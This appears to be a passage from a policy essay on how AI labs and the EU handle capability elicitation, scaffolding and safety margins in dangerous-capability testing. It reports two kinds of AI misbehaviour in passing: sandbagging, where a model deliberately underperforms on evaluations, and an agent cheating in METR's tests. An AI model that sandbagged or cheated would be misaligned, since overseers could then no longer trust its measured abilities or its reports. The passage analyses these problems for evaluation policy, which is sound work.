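Policymakers also learn about AI from academic studies, which often test models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and could measure, for 12,668 of them, how far the tested model was behind the best public model at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. An earlier version, which Starace cites, covered 4,766 papers and found a gap of 10.85 points.

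The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers state when the tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also tend to use newer models, or the estimated dates may make the gap look larger than it is.

This index measures the choice of model, not the quality of the harness. The papers' omissions are more relevant to wrappers. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off, yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so it's unknown how many of those conclusions would change with a better model or harness.

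### What the companies and the EU require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as one of those elements. The latest company frameworks differ in how specific they are about it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about wrappers. OpenAI aims to approximate what a relevant attacker could get from the model, using the highest-capability settings and the "best presently-available scaffolds". It also tests a version that almost never refuses, because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it even if it could have done it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include training the model further.

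A better wrapper may not help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company seeks to apply appropriate scaffolding and inference compute, so that its tests cover systems people are likely to build with the model. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own risk assessors. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does, and may use its own progress as evidence. That seems reasonable, because a lab that wants to speed up its research already has a strong incentive to build good harnesses.

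Anthropic has moved away from detailed rules. It once had rules about using 1% of compute for elicitation and about a sixfold buffer. In 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no specific rule on scaffolding or elicitation in its main text. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its reasoning.

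The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. Developers who sign it agree to match the effort that realistic attackers would make and the tools that ordinary users would have, and to leave a safety margin in case tests have missed some of a model's ability. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

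The companies describe their margins in words. Google sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises "appropriate safety margins" and says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. In May 2025, Anthropic required stronger safeguards unless a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the relevant thresholds.

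A single margin for all tests would be hard to defend because wrapper gains range from almost nothing between mature coding products to 80 points for GPT-6 Astra at low effort on ARC-AGI-3. A sixfold compute buffer would also be too small for a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 20, if that gain applied to a dangerous task. But without any number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has kept to its margin. A lab could publish a separate margin for each test, along with the wrapper gains it used to estimate that margin.

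OpenAI applied its precautionary rule to Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model had reached that level, so waiting for proof would have delayed the warning by more than three weeks. The company described what the model could do "with the right tools and access", so the judgement was about the model with a wrapper.

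Companies mostly decide for themselves when to retest a model. OpenAI monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". Google requires a new assessment when a later version of a model has improved enough to undermine the earlier safety case, and may test more often if progress is fast. Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, so it has a regular chance to reconsider older ones. A firmer rule might require a retest whenever a public wrapper raises a model's score on a related benchmark by more than half the safety margin.

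### When a wrapper overstates the danger

A lab can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If its engineers tune a harness on the same hacking tasks they use for the final test, the score is no longer a lower bound on what the model could do elsewhere. The same is true if the agent cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

A false alarm may lead a lab to withhold a useful model from people who defend computer systems, and repeated false alarms could make people more likely to ignore a real one.

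Still, success with a specialised harness can be good evidence of danger. Someone who wants to attack one kind of industrial controller doesn't need an agent that is good at everything, and may well build a harness for that job. The important question is whether the harness works on controllers its builder hasn't tested. The claim that a model can automate AI research is much broader, so success with a harness tuned to a few research tasks is weaker support for it.

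Missing a severe danger is usually worse than a short delay, so it makes sense for a lab to act on a high score from a specialised harness while it tests the harness on new tasks. Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of hacking tasks in a general harness and 70% in one tuned on those tasks. On new tasks of similar difficulty, it scores 40% in the general harness and 45% in the tuned one. Most of the 30-point gain was therefore specific to the first set, and the lab should compare 45%, plus its safety margin, with the threshold.
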